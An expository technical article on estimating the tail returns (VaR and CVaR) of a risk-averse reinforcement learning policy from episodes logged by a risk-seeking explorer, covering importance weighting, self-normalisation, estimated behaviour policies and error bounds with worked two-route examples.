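# Estimating a risk-averse policy's tail returns from data collected by a risk-seeking explorer

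## Why one policy explores and another is judged

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state (such as a robot's position or a patient's blood sugar), picks an action and receives a numerical reward, which may be negative. The agent's policy gives the probability of picking each available action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its return is the sum of its rewards, sometimes with later rewards discounted. Policies and environments usually both involve chance, so the same policy produces a distribution of returns across episodes. Most reinforcement learning methods use only the mean of that distribution.

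The mean return is a poor measure of a policy when one terrible episode matters more than many slightly better ones, so risk-averse methods use the lower end of the return distribution instead. But a policy that avoids bad outcomes also tends to avoid unfamiliar states, so it may learn slowly or stop improving. One solution is to collect data with a more risk-seeking policy, the explorer, and use that data to train a risk-averse policy for deployment. The risk-averse policy's returns then have to be estimated from the explorer's episodes, a task called off-policy evaluation. This is hardest for the worst outcomes, because they are rare and the explorer often took actions the risk-averse policy would not.

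### Measuring the worst outcomes

Two common measures of the lower end of a policy's returns use a tail fraction α, the share of worst episodes under consideration. Value at risk (VaR) is the return that separates the worst α of episodes from the rest. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over that worst α. For a policy with ten equally likely returns of −20, −6, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, the VaR at α = 20% is −6 and the CVaR is (−20 − 6)/2 = −13. If the −20 were −2,000 instead, the VaR would still be −6, but the CVaR would drop to −1,003. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001), whose title is the name for CVaR in much of finance, explains that VaR gives the minimum loss in the worst cases, while CVaR gives the expected loss in them.

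A complication arises when the cutoff falls inside a lump of probability. With α = 25%, the worst quarter of the ten returns above consists of two and a half of them. The natural answer is to count −20 and −6 in full and the next return, 2, at half weight, which gives (−20 − 6 + 1)/2.5 = −10. Averaging every return up to and including the cutoff would give −8, which is too rosy, since it covers the worst 30%. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, state the general rule. Let R be the return and let q be the smallest value for which the probability of R ≤ q is at least α. Then

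$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\mathbf{1}\{R \le q\}\big] + q\,\big(\alpha - P(R \le q)\big)\Big)$$

The first term adds up everything at or below the cutoff, each return weighted by its probability, and the second takes back whatever exceeds the fraction α. For a smooth distribution there is no excess, and the formula shrinks to the plain conditional average E[R | R ≤ q] that many reinforcement learning papers print as the definition. Lumps are normal in reinforcement learning, though: the agent reaches the goal or it doesn't, the car crashes or it doesn't. An equivalent formula deals with them automatically,

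$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{\nu}\Big\{\nu - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\nu - R)^+\big]\Big\}$$

where (ν − R)⁺ is the shortfall of the return below a trial value ν, and zero if there is none.

### How caution starves a learner of data

More pessimism during learning means less exploration, a trade-off that *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes as inherent. The harm can go well beyond slower learning, as *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) shows with a small navigation task called the Guarded Maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard imposes a penalty that averages 32 points and can be far larger. The long path avoids the guard and has a better CVaR than the short path, but its mean return is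 lower.

Standard risk-averse learners run a batch of episodes and adjust the policy using only the worst few percent (a fraction α). In the maze, those are episodes in which the agent met the guard or never reached the goal. The learner discards episodes that took the long path to the goal, because they count as successes. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and show that it can be permanent. In their maze, as many as 90% of one standard learner's episodes reached neither guard nor goal and ended with the same low return. When all of the worst episodes have the same return, small changes to the policy don't change the CVaR, so the learning signal is zero. They prove that when such a flat stretch covers a share b > α of episodes, the chance of escaping it within n updates of N episodes each is at most n·exp(−2N(b − α)²). For α = 5%, b = 25%, batches of 400 and a million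 updates, that chance is less than one in ten million.

Staying put is a reasonable choice given what such a learner has seen. *Return Capping* (2025) notes that in this maze a policy that never reaches the goal and never meets the guard has a higher CVaR than the best policy on the short path. The policy that never reaches the goal returns −32. On the short path, the worst 5% of episodes are those in which the guard demands more than about 44 points. The demands in those episodes average about 76, which leaves an average return near −60 before any steps are deducted. The long path has a higher CVaR than both, but the learner never included it in the comparison.

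### An optimistic explorer for a careful policy

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in another type of learner and added a separate explorer. They measure safety separately from reward, as a cost where higher values are worse, and require the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes to stay below 5. In their version of the maze, the short path has a cost of 2 without the guard and 20 with it, while the long path always has a cost of 4. If the guard appears in 15% of episodes, the short path's average cost is only 4.7, but its average over the worst 5% is 20, which exceeds the limit.

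McCarthy and colleagues trained each method ten times. A risk-neutral learner took the short path every time. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), an established risk-averse method that explores with the same policy it is training, found the long path in six runs, and in only three when the guard appeared in 10% of episodes. In the runs where it got stuck, it took neither path. They attribute this to conservative exploration, in which WCSAC overestimated the cost of the long path and did not take it often enough to correct the estimate.

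Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC) trains several copies of its value estimates from different random starting points. Data are presumably scarce where the copies disagree, so ORAC uses the spread between them to measure its uncertainty. For exploration only, it raises the estimated reward by a multiple of this spread and lowers the estimated tail cost by another multiple (three and two standard deviations, respectively, in the maze). It then shifts the careful policy's usual action in the direction that most improves the optimistic reward minus a weighted optimistic tail cost. The weight on cost falls when the optimistic tail cost is under the limit, so the explorer gives more priority to reward. ORAC limits the shift by capping how far the explorer's action probabilities can differ from the careful policy's, and this cap shrinks to zero over training. The careful policy learns by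 the ordinary WCSAC updates.

With this explorer, the careful policy found the long path in all ten runs, and in eight of ten with the rarer guard. It took 230,000 steps on average, compared with 308,000 for WCSAC. With the rarer guard, the averages were 263,000 and 425,000. These averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps. Besides the explorer's optimism, a small bonus in one corner of the maze encouraged exploration. McCarthy and colleagues added it after early agents explored the long path too little.

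They then compared the two methods on two Safety-Gymnasium robot navigation tasks, PointGoal1 and PointButton1, and on CityLearn, a simulator in which the agent manages the energy use of a building that occasionally loses power.

| Task | Worst share of episodes | Limit on their average cost | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC | Tail cost, WCSAC | Tail cost, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 50% | 10 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
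| PointGoal1 | 25% | 10 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1 | 50% | 10 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1 | 25% | 10 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| CityLearn | 5% | 720 | −1,417.6 | −1,299.3 | 699.7 | 702.8 |

These gains are modest. Most of the differences on the navigation tasks are smaller than the spread between training runs, and both methods exceeded the limit on PointButton1 with the stricter setting. In CityLearn, the reward improved by about 8% at nearly the same tail cost, but WCSAC's runs differed by roughly as much. The maze is much stronger evidence, because the explorer found a behavior there that the cautious learner often missed entirely.

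Later work suggests that a separate explorer is one remedy among several. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) adapted ORAC and tested whether the worst 10% of episodes stayed within a cost budget on eight tasks. Every training run passed on three of the four locomotion tasks, but none of the four navigation tasks yielded a safe tail. When they removed the optimistic shift on two of the locomotion tasks, the tails stayed safe. In the maze, *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) added a value-at-risk term to the learning objective and reached a stable risk-averse policy without a second policy. Risk-seeking exploration probably helps most where good cautious behaviour is hard to find by chance.

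The idea of exploring optimistically to learn a risk-averse policy goes back at least to *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019). Its algorithm estimates a return distribution for each action in each state and makes it more optimistic before comparing actions by CVaR. If F(x) is the estimated probability that the return is at most x, and the agent has tried the action n times in that state, the algorithm replaces F(x) with F(x) − c/√n, or with zero if that is negative, for every x below the highest possible return. The constant c sets the degree of optimism. This moves probability from the worst outcomes to the highest possible return. With c = 1, the algorithm moves the worst half of the distribution for an action tried four times, but only the worst 1% for an action tried 10,000 times.

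In simulations of machine replacement, HIV treatment and insulin dosing, Keramati and colleagues' method found policies with a good CVaR (over the worst 25% of outcomes) faster than methods that explore by occasional random actions. It also led to fewer bad outcomes during training. For three simulated diabetes patients, the share of training episodes with severely high or low blood sugar fell from 11.2% to 4.2%, from 2.3% to 1.4% and from 3.3% to 1.7%. Keramati and colleagues treat this as a side benefit of learning quickly. They distinguish their aim from safe exploration and recommend the method where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic. ORAC doesn't guarantee safety during training either.

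### Optimism and the taste for long shots

An explorer can take risks because it does not know the odds of each outcome, or because it likes to gamble even when it knows them. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a biased coin. More flips reduce uncertainty about the coin's bias (epistemic uncertainty) but not the randomness of the next flip (aleatory uncertainty). Optimism is a response to epistemic uncertainty and should fade as data come in, as the term c/√n does, while risk-seeking is a response to aleatory uncertainty and need not fade.

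Randomness in the returns and uncertainty from limited data are easy to confuse in practice, because an estimated return distribution mixes them. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested explorers on ten slot-machine arms. The best arm had a standard deviation of 1, and the others had 5. Their naive explorer scored each arm by its estimated mean plus a bonus, which was a multiple of its estimated standard deviation. With a multiple of one, a noisy arm outranks the best arm unless the best arm's mean is more than 4 higher, and more data does not help. The explorer kept pulling noisy arms. Multiplying the bonus by a factor that falls like √(log t / t), where t counts the steps so far, fixed the problem. Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2024), in *A unified uncertainty-aware exploration*, likewise report that simply adding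 the two uncertainties leads to excessive risk-taking.

Some researchers make agents risk-seeking on purpose. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), an agent in a grid world maximises the average of its best outcomes, whereas CVaR averages the worst. The agent accepts a lower expected return for a higher best case. *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts training with a risk-seeking agent and gradually moves to the intended level of risk. This sped up learning, but lengthening the transition made the results worse. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a risk-seeking objective to language models, whose initial training leaves them with a narrow range of answers.

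Both kinds of boldness change which episodes are recorded. An optimistic explorer visits parts of the environment where it has little data, which may well include the long path through the maze, and moves back toward the careful policy as it learns. A risk-seeking explorer pursues the best possible outcomes even where it already has plenty of data, so it can run for years and still record very little of the safe behaviour that makes up the careful policy. This makes the careful policy harder to evaluate from a risk-seeking explorer's data, which is the case in the example below.

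### Two routes

An agent makes a single choice between a short route and a long one.

| Route | Usual return | Bad return | Probability of the bad return | Mean return | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | −100 | 0.05 | 4.5 | −100 |
| Long | 8 | −100 | 0.002 | 7.784 | −13.6 |

The explorer, β, takes the short route in 95% of episodes and the long route in the other 5%. The short route has a worse average return, but the best half of its returns averages 10, against 8 for the long route, and a risk-seeking policy chooses by upper-tail averages like these. The careful policy, π, always takes the long route.

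The careful policy's CVaR follows from the rule for lumps. Disasters make up only 0.2% of its episodes, so the worst 1% consists of that 0.2% plus another 0.8% of perfectly ordinary episodes that return 8:

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.01} = \frac{0.002 \times (-100) + 0.008 \times 8}{0.01} = \frac{-0.2 + 0.064}{0.01} = -13.6$$

The formula with the trial value gives the same CVaR at ν = 8, since 8 − (0.002 × 108)/0.01 = −13.6. Cruder measures do not show the danger. The VaR at 1% is 8, the return of a normal day. The plain conditional average, taken over all returns no higher than 8, covers every episode and so equals the mean, 7.784. The CVaR is also very sensitive to the long route's chance of disaster, the one number that is hard to learn. If that chance were 0.003 instead of 0.002, the CVaR would be −24.4, and at 0.001 it would be −2.8.

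The explorer's episodes, by contrast, end in disaster 4.76% of the time, so its own CVaR for the worst 1% is −100. A record of 10,000 episodes would contain about 476 disasters, about 475 of them on a route that the careful policy never takes. About 500 episodes would follow the long route, and about one of those would end in disaster. If the explorer had never taken the long route, its record would contain no information about it. To try to recover the figure of −13.6 from the explorer's record, an analyst can give the long-route episodes more weight, in proportion to how much more likely the careful policy is than the explorer to choose that route.

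## Reweighting the explorer's episodes

In the two-route example, the careful policy is 20 times as likely as the explorer to take the long route (100% against 5%), so each recorded long-route episode has to count as 20. This factor, called the episode's importance weight, is the probability of its actions under the careful policy divided by their probability under the explorer. Short-route episodes get a weight of zero because the careful policy never takes that route.

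### The weight of a whole episode

Most tasks involve many choices. The environment draws a first state s₁, the policy picks an action a₁, the environment responds with a reward r₁ and a next state s₂, and so on for H steps. The probability of the whole episode under the careful policy is the product of the probabilities of these events,

$$P_\pi = p(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi(a_h\mid s_h)\;p(r_h, s_{h+1}\mid s_h, a_h)$$

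where p stands for the environment's own probabilities. Under the explorer, β replaces π and everything else stays the same. Dividing one probability by the other cancels every p and leaves

$$w = \frac{P_\pi}{P_\beta} = \prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\beta(a_h\mid s_h)}$$

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) uses this identity to explain why the standard weighted estimate of a mean return is unbiased.

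The cancellation makes the method practical because an analyst can compute both policies' action probabilities but rarely knows how likely a guard is to appear or how a patient's blood sugar will respond to insulin. In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) prove that the same ratio holds when the policies see only part of the state, and when the environment's response depends on everything that happened earlier in the episode. The environment must still behave the same way for both policies.

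Suppose an episode has three junctions, and at each one the careful policy takes the safer turn with probability 0.9 and the explorer takes it with probability 0.5. An episode with three safe turns has a weight of 1.8³ ≈ 5.8. Two safe turns and one risky turn give 1.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.65, and three risky turns give 0.2³ = 0.008. The explorer is equally likely to produce any of the eight sequences, and their average weight is exactly 1.

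The weights average 1 for any pair of policies, as long as the explorer could have done everything the careful policy might do, a condition called support. Without support, some of the careful policy's episodes can never appear in the record, and reweighting cannot recover them. The explorer may also do things the careful policy would never do. This does not violate support, but those episodes get a weight of zero and are wasted. If the careful policy always picks the same action in a given state, a single different choice by the explorer in that state is enough to discard a 200-step episode.

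### From the mean to the whole distribution

The traditional method multiplies each return by its weight and averages the results. This gives the right mean, because the explorer's average of w × R equals the careful policy's average of R. But the weighted returns have the wrong distribution. In the two-route example, they are 0 in 95% of episodes, 160 in 4.99% and −2,000 in 0.01%, although neither route ever returns 160. Their mean of 7.784 is correct, but their worst 1% averages −20 instead of −13.6, and their median is 0 instead of 8.

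The solution is to weight a quantity whose mean is a probability. Let **1**{R ≤ t} equal 1 if an episode's return is at most t, and 0 otherwise. Its mean under the careful policy is F(t), the probability of a return of at most t. A weighted average of this indicator therefore estimates F(t), and repeating the calculation for every t gives the whole return distribution:

$$\hat F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{R_i \le t\}$$

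Reweighting leaves each recorded return unchanged and assigns it probability wᵢ/n, where wᵢ is the episode's weight and n is the number of episodes.

Chandak and colleagues proposed this estimator for tasks with many steps. They prove that it is unbiased at every t and that its largest error over all t shrinks to zero as the record grows. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, independently derived it for contextual bandits, tasks where the agent sees a situation, makes one choice and receives one reward. Both groups then calculate the mean, variance, CVaR or any other measure from the estimated distribution as if it were the true one, which is known as a plug-in estimate. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) still estimates the distribution first and then calculates the risk measure from it.

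To estimate the VaR, an analyst sorts the returns from worst to best and adds up their probabilities wᵢ/n until the total reaches α. The return at that point is the estimate, q̂. The simplest plug-in CVaR adds up all returns at or below q̂, each multiplied by its probability, and divides by α:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q}\frac{w_i}{n}\,R_i$$

This works for smooth distributions, where the probabilities up to q̂ add up to almost exactly α, but it can fail badly when many episodes have the same return. Suppose a record of 10,000 episodes contains 500 on the long route, one of which ends in disaster. Then q̂ is 8, the sum includes every long-route episode, and the formula gives 7.784/0.01 = 778.4.

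For such distributions, Chandak and colleagues use a different version:

$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha = \hat q - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i}{n}\,(\hat q - R_i)^+$$

This is the earlier formula with the trial value ν set to q̂ and the expectation replaced by a weighted sum. It gives −13.6 for the same record, which is the correct answer. The paper's appendix prints the underlying definition as a minimum over trial values, but it should be a maximum.

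### What 10,000 episodes reveal about the long route

Reweighting gives the roughly 475 disasters on the short route zero weight. Each of the roughly 500 long-route episodes adds 20/10,000 = 0.002 to the estimated distribution. The expected number of disasters among them is one, but the actual number, and therefore the estimate, varies from record to record.

| Disasters on the long route | Probability | Estimated chance of disaster | Estimated CVaR, worst 1% |
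|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.002 | −13.6 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.004 | −35.2 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.006 | −56.8 |
| 4 or more | 0.02 | 0.008 or more | −78.4 or −100 |

The average estimate over many records is very close to the true value of −13.6. But an analyst has only one record, and 37% of records contain no disaster on the long route, which makes the route look perfectly safe. Each additional disaster lowers the estimate by 21.6. The weights correct for how often the explorer chose each route, but not for how many disasters happened to occur on the long one. They also reduce the effective sample size from 10,000 episodes to about 500.

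### When the weights do not sum to one

The table assumes exactly 500 long-route episodes, but the actual number has a standard deviation of about 22. With 522 such episodes, the estimated probabilities add up to 1.044, and with 478 they add up to 0.956, so F̂ is not a valid distribution in either case. If none of the 522 episodes ended in disaster, the estimated mean would be 1.044 × 8 = 8.35, more than the long route ever returns.

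A total far below 1 can be worse for the tail estimate. If the probabilities add up to less than α, F̂ never reaches α and the VaR is undefined. In that case, Chandak and colleagues use the largest return in the record. In a record of only 100 episodes, there is a 0.6% chance that none takes the long route. All the weights are then zero, and the estimated CVaR is 10, the usual return of a route that the careful policy never takes. Totals this low are more likely in tasks with many steps, where most episodes can have weights close to zero.

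Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n ensures that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{R_i \le t\}}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

This is self-normalisation, or weighted importance sampling, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* lists among the standard improvements to the basic method. In the two-route example, all long-route episodes have the same weight, so the self-normalised estimate is the distribution of the returns recorded on that route. With one disaster, the CVaR estimate is −12.7 if the record has 522 long-route episodes and −14.6 if it has 478. The number of disasters affects the estimate far more than the number of episodes. If all the weights are zero, the formula divides by zero, which at least shows the analyst that the record contains nothing relevant.

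Self-normalisation introduces some bias, as Chandak and colleagues show with a record of one episode. Dividing that episode's weight by itself always gives 1, so the estimate follows the explorer's return distribution, whatever the careful policy would have done. The bias disappears as the record grows, because the average weight approaches 1.

Another option is to replace any value of F̂ above 1 with 1. This clipping does not correct totals below 1, and it rarely affects the lower tail, where F̂ is usually far below 1.

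In their bandit paper, Huang and colleagues compared plain and self-normalised weights on PageBlocks and OptDigits, two classification datasets turned into one-step decision tasks. The policy under evaluation sampled labels from a trained classifier's predicted probabilities. The explorer followed that policy 10% of the time and otherwise chose at random. Over 500 runs, the self-normalised estimate of the reward distribution was at least as accurate as the plain one. The bias from self-normalising seems to do little harm in practice, at least for one-step tasks.

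### Estimating F or 1 − F

An analyst can also estimate the probability that the return exceeds t, by weighting the indicator **1**{R > t}, and subtract the result from 1. With self-normalised weights this gives the same answer, because the two probabilities add up to 1. With plain weights the answers differ, and so do their variances:

$$\text{estimating } F \text{ directly:}\quad \tfrac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w^2\,\mathbf{1}\{R\le t\}\big] - F(t)^2\Big)$$

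$$\text{going through } 1-F\text{:}\quad \tfrac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w^2\,\mathbf{1}\{R> t\}\big] - (1-F(t))^2\Big)$$

For low t, few episodes have a return of at most t, so the first formula includes few squared weights and the second includes nearly all of them. For example, the long route's chance of disaster is 0.002. With 10,000 episodes, the direct estimate of this chance has a standard deviation of 0.002, while the estimate through 1 − F has a standard deviation of 0.044. If the data contain 478 long-route episodes and one disaster, the estimate through 1 − F gives a 4.6% chance of disaster and a CVaR of −100. With 522 long-route episodes and one disaster, it gives a chance of −4.2%.

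With plain weights, F is normally better for the lower tail and 1 − F for the upper tail. This may not hold if the worst episodes have much larger weights than the rest.

*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) derives the variance step by step for longer tasks, and its formula is consistent with this. One term is the variance of w × F(t | s, a) over the explorer's choice of action, where F(t | s, a) is the return distribution after taking action a in state s. This term is small for low t, where F(t | s, a) is close to 0. Estimating 1 − F instead replaces F(t | s, a) with 1 − F(t | s, a) in this term, which makes it small for high t.

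They write that, for rewards, estimating F through 1 − F gives lower variance for risk-averse measures that emphasise the lower tail. This contradicts their formula and is probably a slip, since the claim would be true of costs, where high values are bad.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues supports the formula. In Cliffwalk, an agent crosses a small grid beside a cliff, with a cost of 1 per step and 100 for stepping off, and a 5% chance of slipping toward the cliff at each step. Because the outcomes are costs, the worst ones are in the upper tail. Estimating F through 1 − F was far more accurate for the CVaR over the worst 25% of episodes, while estimating F directly was more accurate for the average of the best outcomes. They also tested a combination that uses whichever estimate has the lower sample variance at each t, and it never did worse than either method alone.

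### Tests of the weighted distribution

Chandak and colleagues tested their estimator on three simulated tasks: treating type 1 diabetes, recommending items, and navigating a grid world where the agent observes only part of the state. They trained a near-optimal policy for evaluation and mixed it half and half with random actions to create the explorer. In the grid world, a second explorer used the trained policy 75% of the time. Across 30 trials, the method accurately estimated the mean, variance, quantiles and CVaR. It also accurately estimated the full return distribution, for which they used about 95,000 episodes.

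These explorers were much easier to correct for than a risk-seeking one. An explorer that follows the evaluated policy half the time takes each action at least half as often as that policy does, so the ratio at any single step is at most 2, compared with 20 in the two-route example. Choosing actions at random also doesn't favor risky ones. The experiments confirm that the estimator works when the two policies overlap well, but they don't test it on the kind of data a risk-seeking explorer would collect.

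The explorer in the bandit experiments was less similar to the target policy, with ratios of up to 10, but each episode had only one step. On PageBlocks, Huang and colleagues estimated the variance of the rewards from the weighted distribution, with a mean squared error about six to seven times lower than that of an earlier method designed specifically for variances. For the mean, the error with 100 samples fell from 0.0075 to 0.0044. The plain weighted distribution has the same mean as the traditional estimate, so this second gain presumably comes from clipping or from how they calculated the mean.

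### What the explorer has to log

Calculating the weights requires the probability the explorer gave each action when it took it. An explorer's policy changes as it learns, so the final policy's probabilities can't be used for earlier episodes. Suppose the explorer takes the long route 9% of the time in the first 5,000 episodes and 1% of the time in the last 5,000. The record again contains about 500 long-route episodes, of which 450 have a weight of 11.1 and 50 have a weight of 100. An analyst who used the final 1% throughout would give all of them a weight of 100. With plain weights, a single disaster would then put the CVaR at −100.

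Even with the correct probabilities, the CVaR estimate depends heavily on when a disaster occurs. One early disaster gives an estimate of −4, and one late disaster gives −100. The analyst can remove this dependence on timing by dividing by the average probability over all versions of the explorer, which is 5%. Every long-route episode then has a weight of 20 again. Chandak and colleagues mention this approach, called multiple importance sampling, and note that it also relaxes the support condition, requiring only that some version of the explorer could have taken each action. But the analyst needs saved copies of every version to calculate the probability that each one would have given to actions taken by the others. The basic method requires only one logged number per action.

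Chandak and colleagues' proofs also assume independent episodes. A learning explorer violates this assumption because its policy in episode 500 depends on the first 499. The plain estimate of F remains unbiased if every version of the explorer has support, since the argument for unbiasedness applies to each episode given the ones before it. Error calculations that rely on independence need more care.

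If nobody logged the probabilities, as when the explorer was a doctor or a driver, the analyst can estimate them from the recorded actions. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019) found in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* that this often works better than using the true probabilities. The two-route example shows why. If the explorer took the long route 522 times in 10,000, the route's estimated probability is 5.22% and the weight is 19.2 instead of 20. The weights then add up to exactly 10,000, as they would after self-normalisation. In longer tasks, the same correction applies in every state where the explorer picked some actions more or less often than expected.

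In a small grid world, estimated probabilities reduced the error of every weighting method that Hanna and colleagues tested, but only when they were estimated from the same episodes being reweighted. Probabilities estimated from a separate set of episodes made the results worse, especially in small samples, because they could not correct for chance variation in the reweighted episodes. In a second task, with continuous movement, estimated probabilities helped the plain method but made little difference to the self-normalised one. On two simulated robots, with 400 episodes each, they reduced the error clearly for one and by a statistically insignificant amount for the other.

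Reweighting with estimated action probabilities gives biased estimates, but they converge to the right answer if the analyst's model of the explorer can represent its true policy. Letting the estimated probabilities depend on earlier states and actions, even when the explorer ignored them, reduced the error in large samples but often increased it in small ones. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) attributes this to lower variance in large samples and added bias in small ones.

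Hanna and colleagues studied only mean returns. Chandak and colleagues argue that the findings extend to the return distribution because F̂(t) is itself the mean of a weighted indicator, although their guaranteed confidence bands no longer apply.

Estimated probabilities can fail completely if the explorer acted on information missing from the record. Suppose that 10% of days are foggy and that disasters on the long route happen only in fog, with a probability of 2%, so the overall probability is again 0.2%. A human driver takes the long route on 41% of foggy days and 1% of clear days, or 5% of all days. If the record omits the weather, the analyst estimates a probability of 5% and gives every long-route episode a weight of 20. Foggy days are overrepresented among those episodes, so with more episodes the estimated chance of disaster approaches 1.64% instead of 0.2%, and the CVaR estimate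 approaches −100. If the driver's actual probabilities had been available, foggy episodes would have had a weight of 2.4 and clear ones a weight of 100, and the CVaR estimate would have approached −13.6 even without a record of the weather.

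## How large the error is

The error of a reweighted estimate depends first on how unequal the weights are, which analysts usually summarise with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals n if all weights are the same and 1 if a single episode has all the weight. In the two-route record, 500 episodes have a weight of 20 and 9,500 have a weight of zero, so it is 10,000²/(500 × 20²) = 500. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020) explain in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* that it is approximately n/E[w²], where E[w²] is the average squared weight of the explorer's episodes. For the two routes, E[w²] is 0.05 × 20² = 20, so 20 of the explorer's episodes are worth about one of the careful policy's.

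A bound from the literature implies that the self-normalised estimate of F(t) has a root-mean-square error of at most √(E[w²]/n), which is 0.045 here. An error of that size is small enough to find the median return, but it is 22 times the long route's chance of disaster.

### Two shortages that multiply

Estimating a CVaR would be hard even if the risk-averse policy had collected the data itself. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) finds that, without privacy protections, the best possible estimator has a worst-case error of order D/√(αn), where D is the range of possible returns and n is the number of episodes. The error depends on αn instead of n because only about αn episodes fall in the tail.

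Of the explorer's 10,000 recorded episodes, about 500 resemble the careful policy's, and only about five of those belong to its worst 1%. Returns on the long route run from −100 to 8, so their range, D, is 108, and D/√5 is about 48. An error of that size would be more than three times the magnitude of the true CVaR, which is −13.6.

High-confidence guarantees need far more data. *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019) proves that the chance of a large error shrinks exponentially with αn. By its formula, with about 1,050 tail episodes there is less than a 5% chance of overestimating the CVaR by at least a tenth of the range, and less than a 5% chance of underestimating it by that much. For the worst 1%, that means 105,000 episodes on the long route, or 2.1 million from the explorer. The bound is conservative, so fewer episodes would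 often be enough.

In the two-route example, the CVaR estimate has a standard deviation of about 21.6, compared with 48 in the worst case, because disasters make up only a fifth of the worst 1%. Each recorded disaster lowers the estimate by 21.6, and the number of disasters has a standard deviation of about one. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves a bound that takes this into account. If losses run from 0 to 1 and their CVaR is C, the main term for large records is of order √(C/(αn)). On that scale the long route has C = 0.2, and √(0.2/5) = 0.2, which is 21.6 in the original units. The bound depends on the true CVaR, so an analyst whose record contains no disaster would estimate C as zero and conclude that the error is tiny.

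Reducing the standard deviation from 21.6 to 2 would take about 117 times as much data, or 1.2 million of the explorer's episodes.

### The worst case for any estimator

A cleverer estimator might do better than reweighting. Huang and colleagues derived a limit on how much better in their paper on longer tasks. For some constant c > 0 that does not depend on the problem, they state that

$$\inf_{\hat\rho}\;\sup_{F}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big|\hat\rho-\text{CVaR}_\alpha(F)\big|\;\ge\;\frac{c\,D}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}{n}}$$

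The left side is the average error of the best estimator ρ̂ on the return distribution F that is hardest for it. The square root on the right is 1/√n_eff, the typical error in estimating F. The factor D/α converts an error in F into an error in the CVaR. If the estimate of F is off by e throughout the tail, probability e is misplaced by a distance of up to D, so the CVaR, which averages over the worst fraction α of episodes, is off by up to eD/α. Huang and colleagues also prove an upper bound of the same form for the reweighted estimate, so they conclude that no other method can improve on that estimate by more than a constant factor.

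The lower bound is too high when α is small. If all weights are 1, it is of order D/(α√n), but Mansouri proves that an error of D/√(αn) is achievable. At α = 1%, the lower bound is ten times the achievable error. For the two-route record, leaving out the constant, Huang and colleagues' formula gives 483, but an error of at most 108 is achievable.

The discrepancy comes from one step of the proof, which constructs two environments with different CVaRs and nearly indistinguishable data. In one of them, every sequence of actions fails with probability α, and in the other it fails slightly less often. To measure how easily data could tell them apart, the proof uses an inequality that holds for failure probabilities near one half. At a failure probability of 1%, it understates the difference by a factor of about 13. With the correct value, the same construction gives

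$$D\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}{\alpha n}} = \frac{D}{\sqrt{\alpha\, n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

up to a constant. This agrees with Mansouri's result when all weights are 1, and it is the 48 calculated above for the two routes.

Errors as large as the original formula's are still possible when the careful policy's worst episodes also have the largest weights. The error of the reweighted CVaR is at most about

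$$\frac{D}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w^2\,\mathbf{1}\{R<q\}\big]}{n}}$$

where q is the VaR, so only the squared weights of tail episodes matter. If these are typical of the careful policy's weights, the average under the root is about α·E[w²], which gives the corrected rate. If nearly all the large weights are in the tail, it is close to E[w²], and the factor 1/α returns in full.

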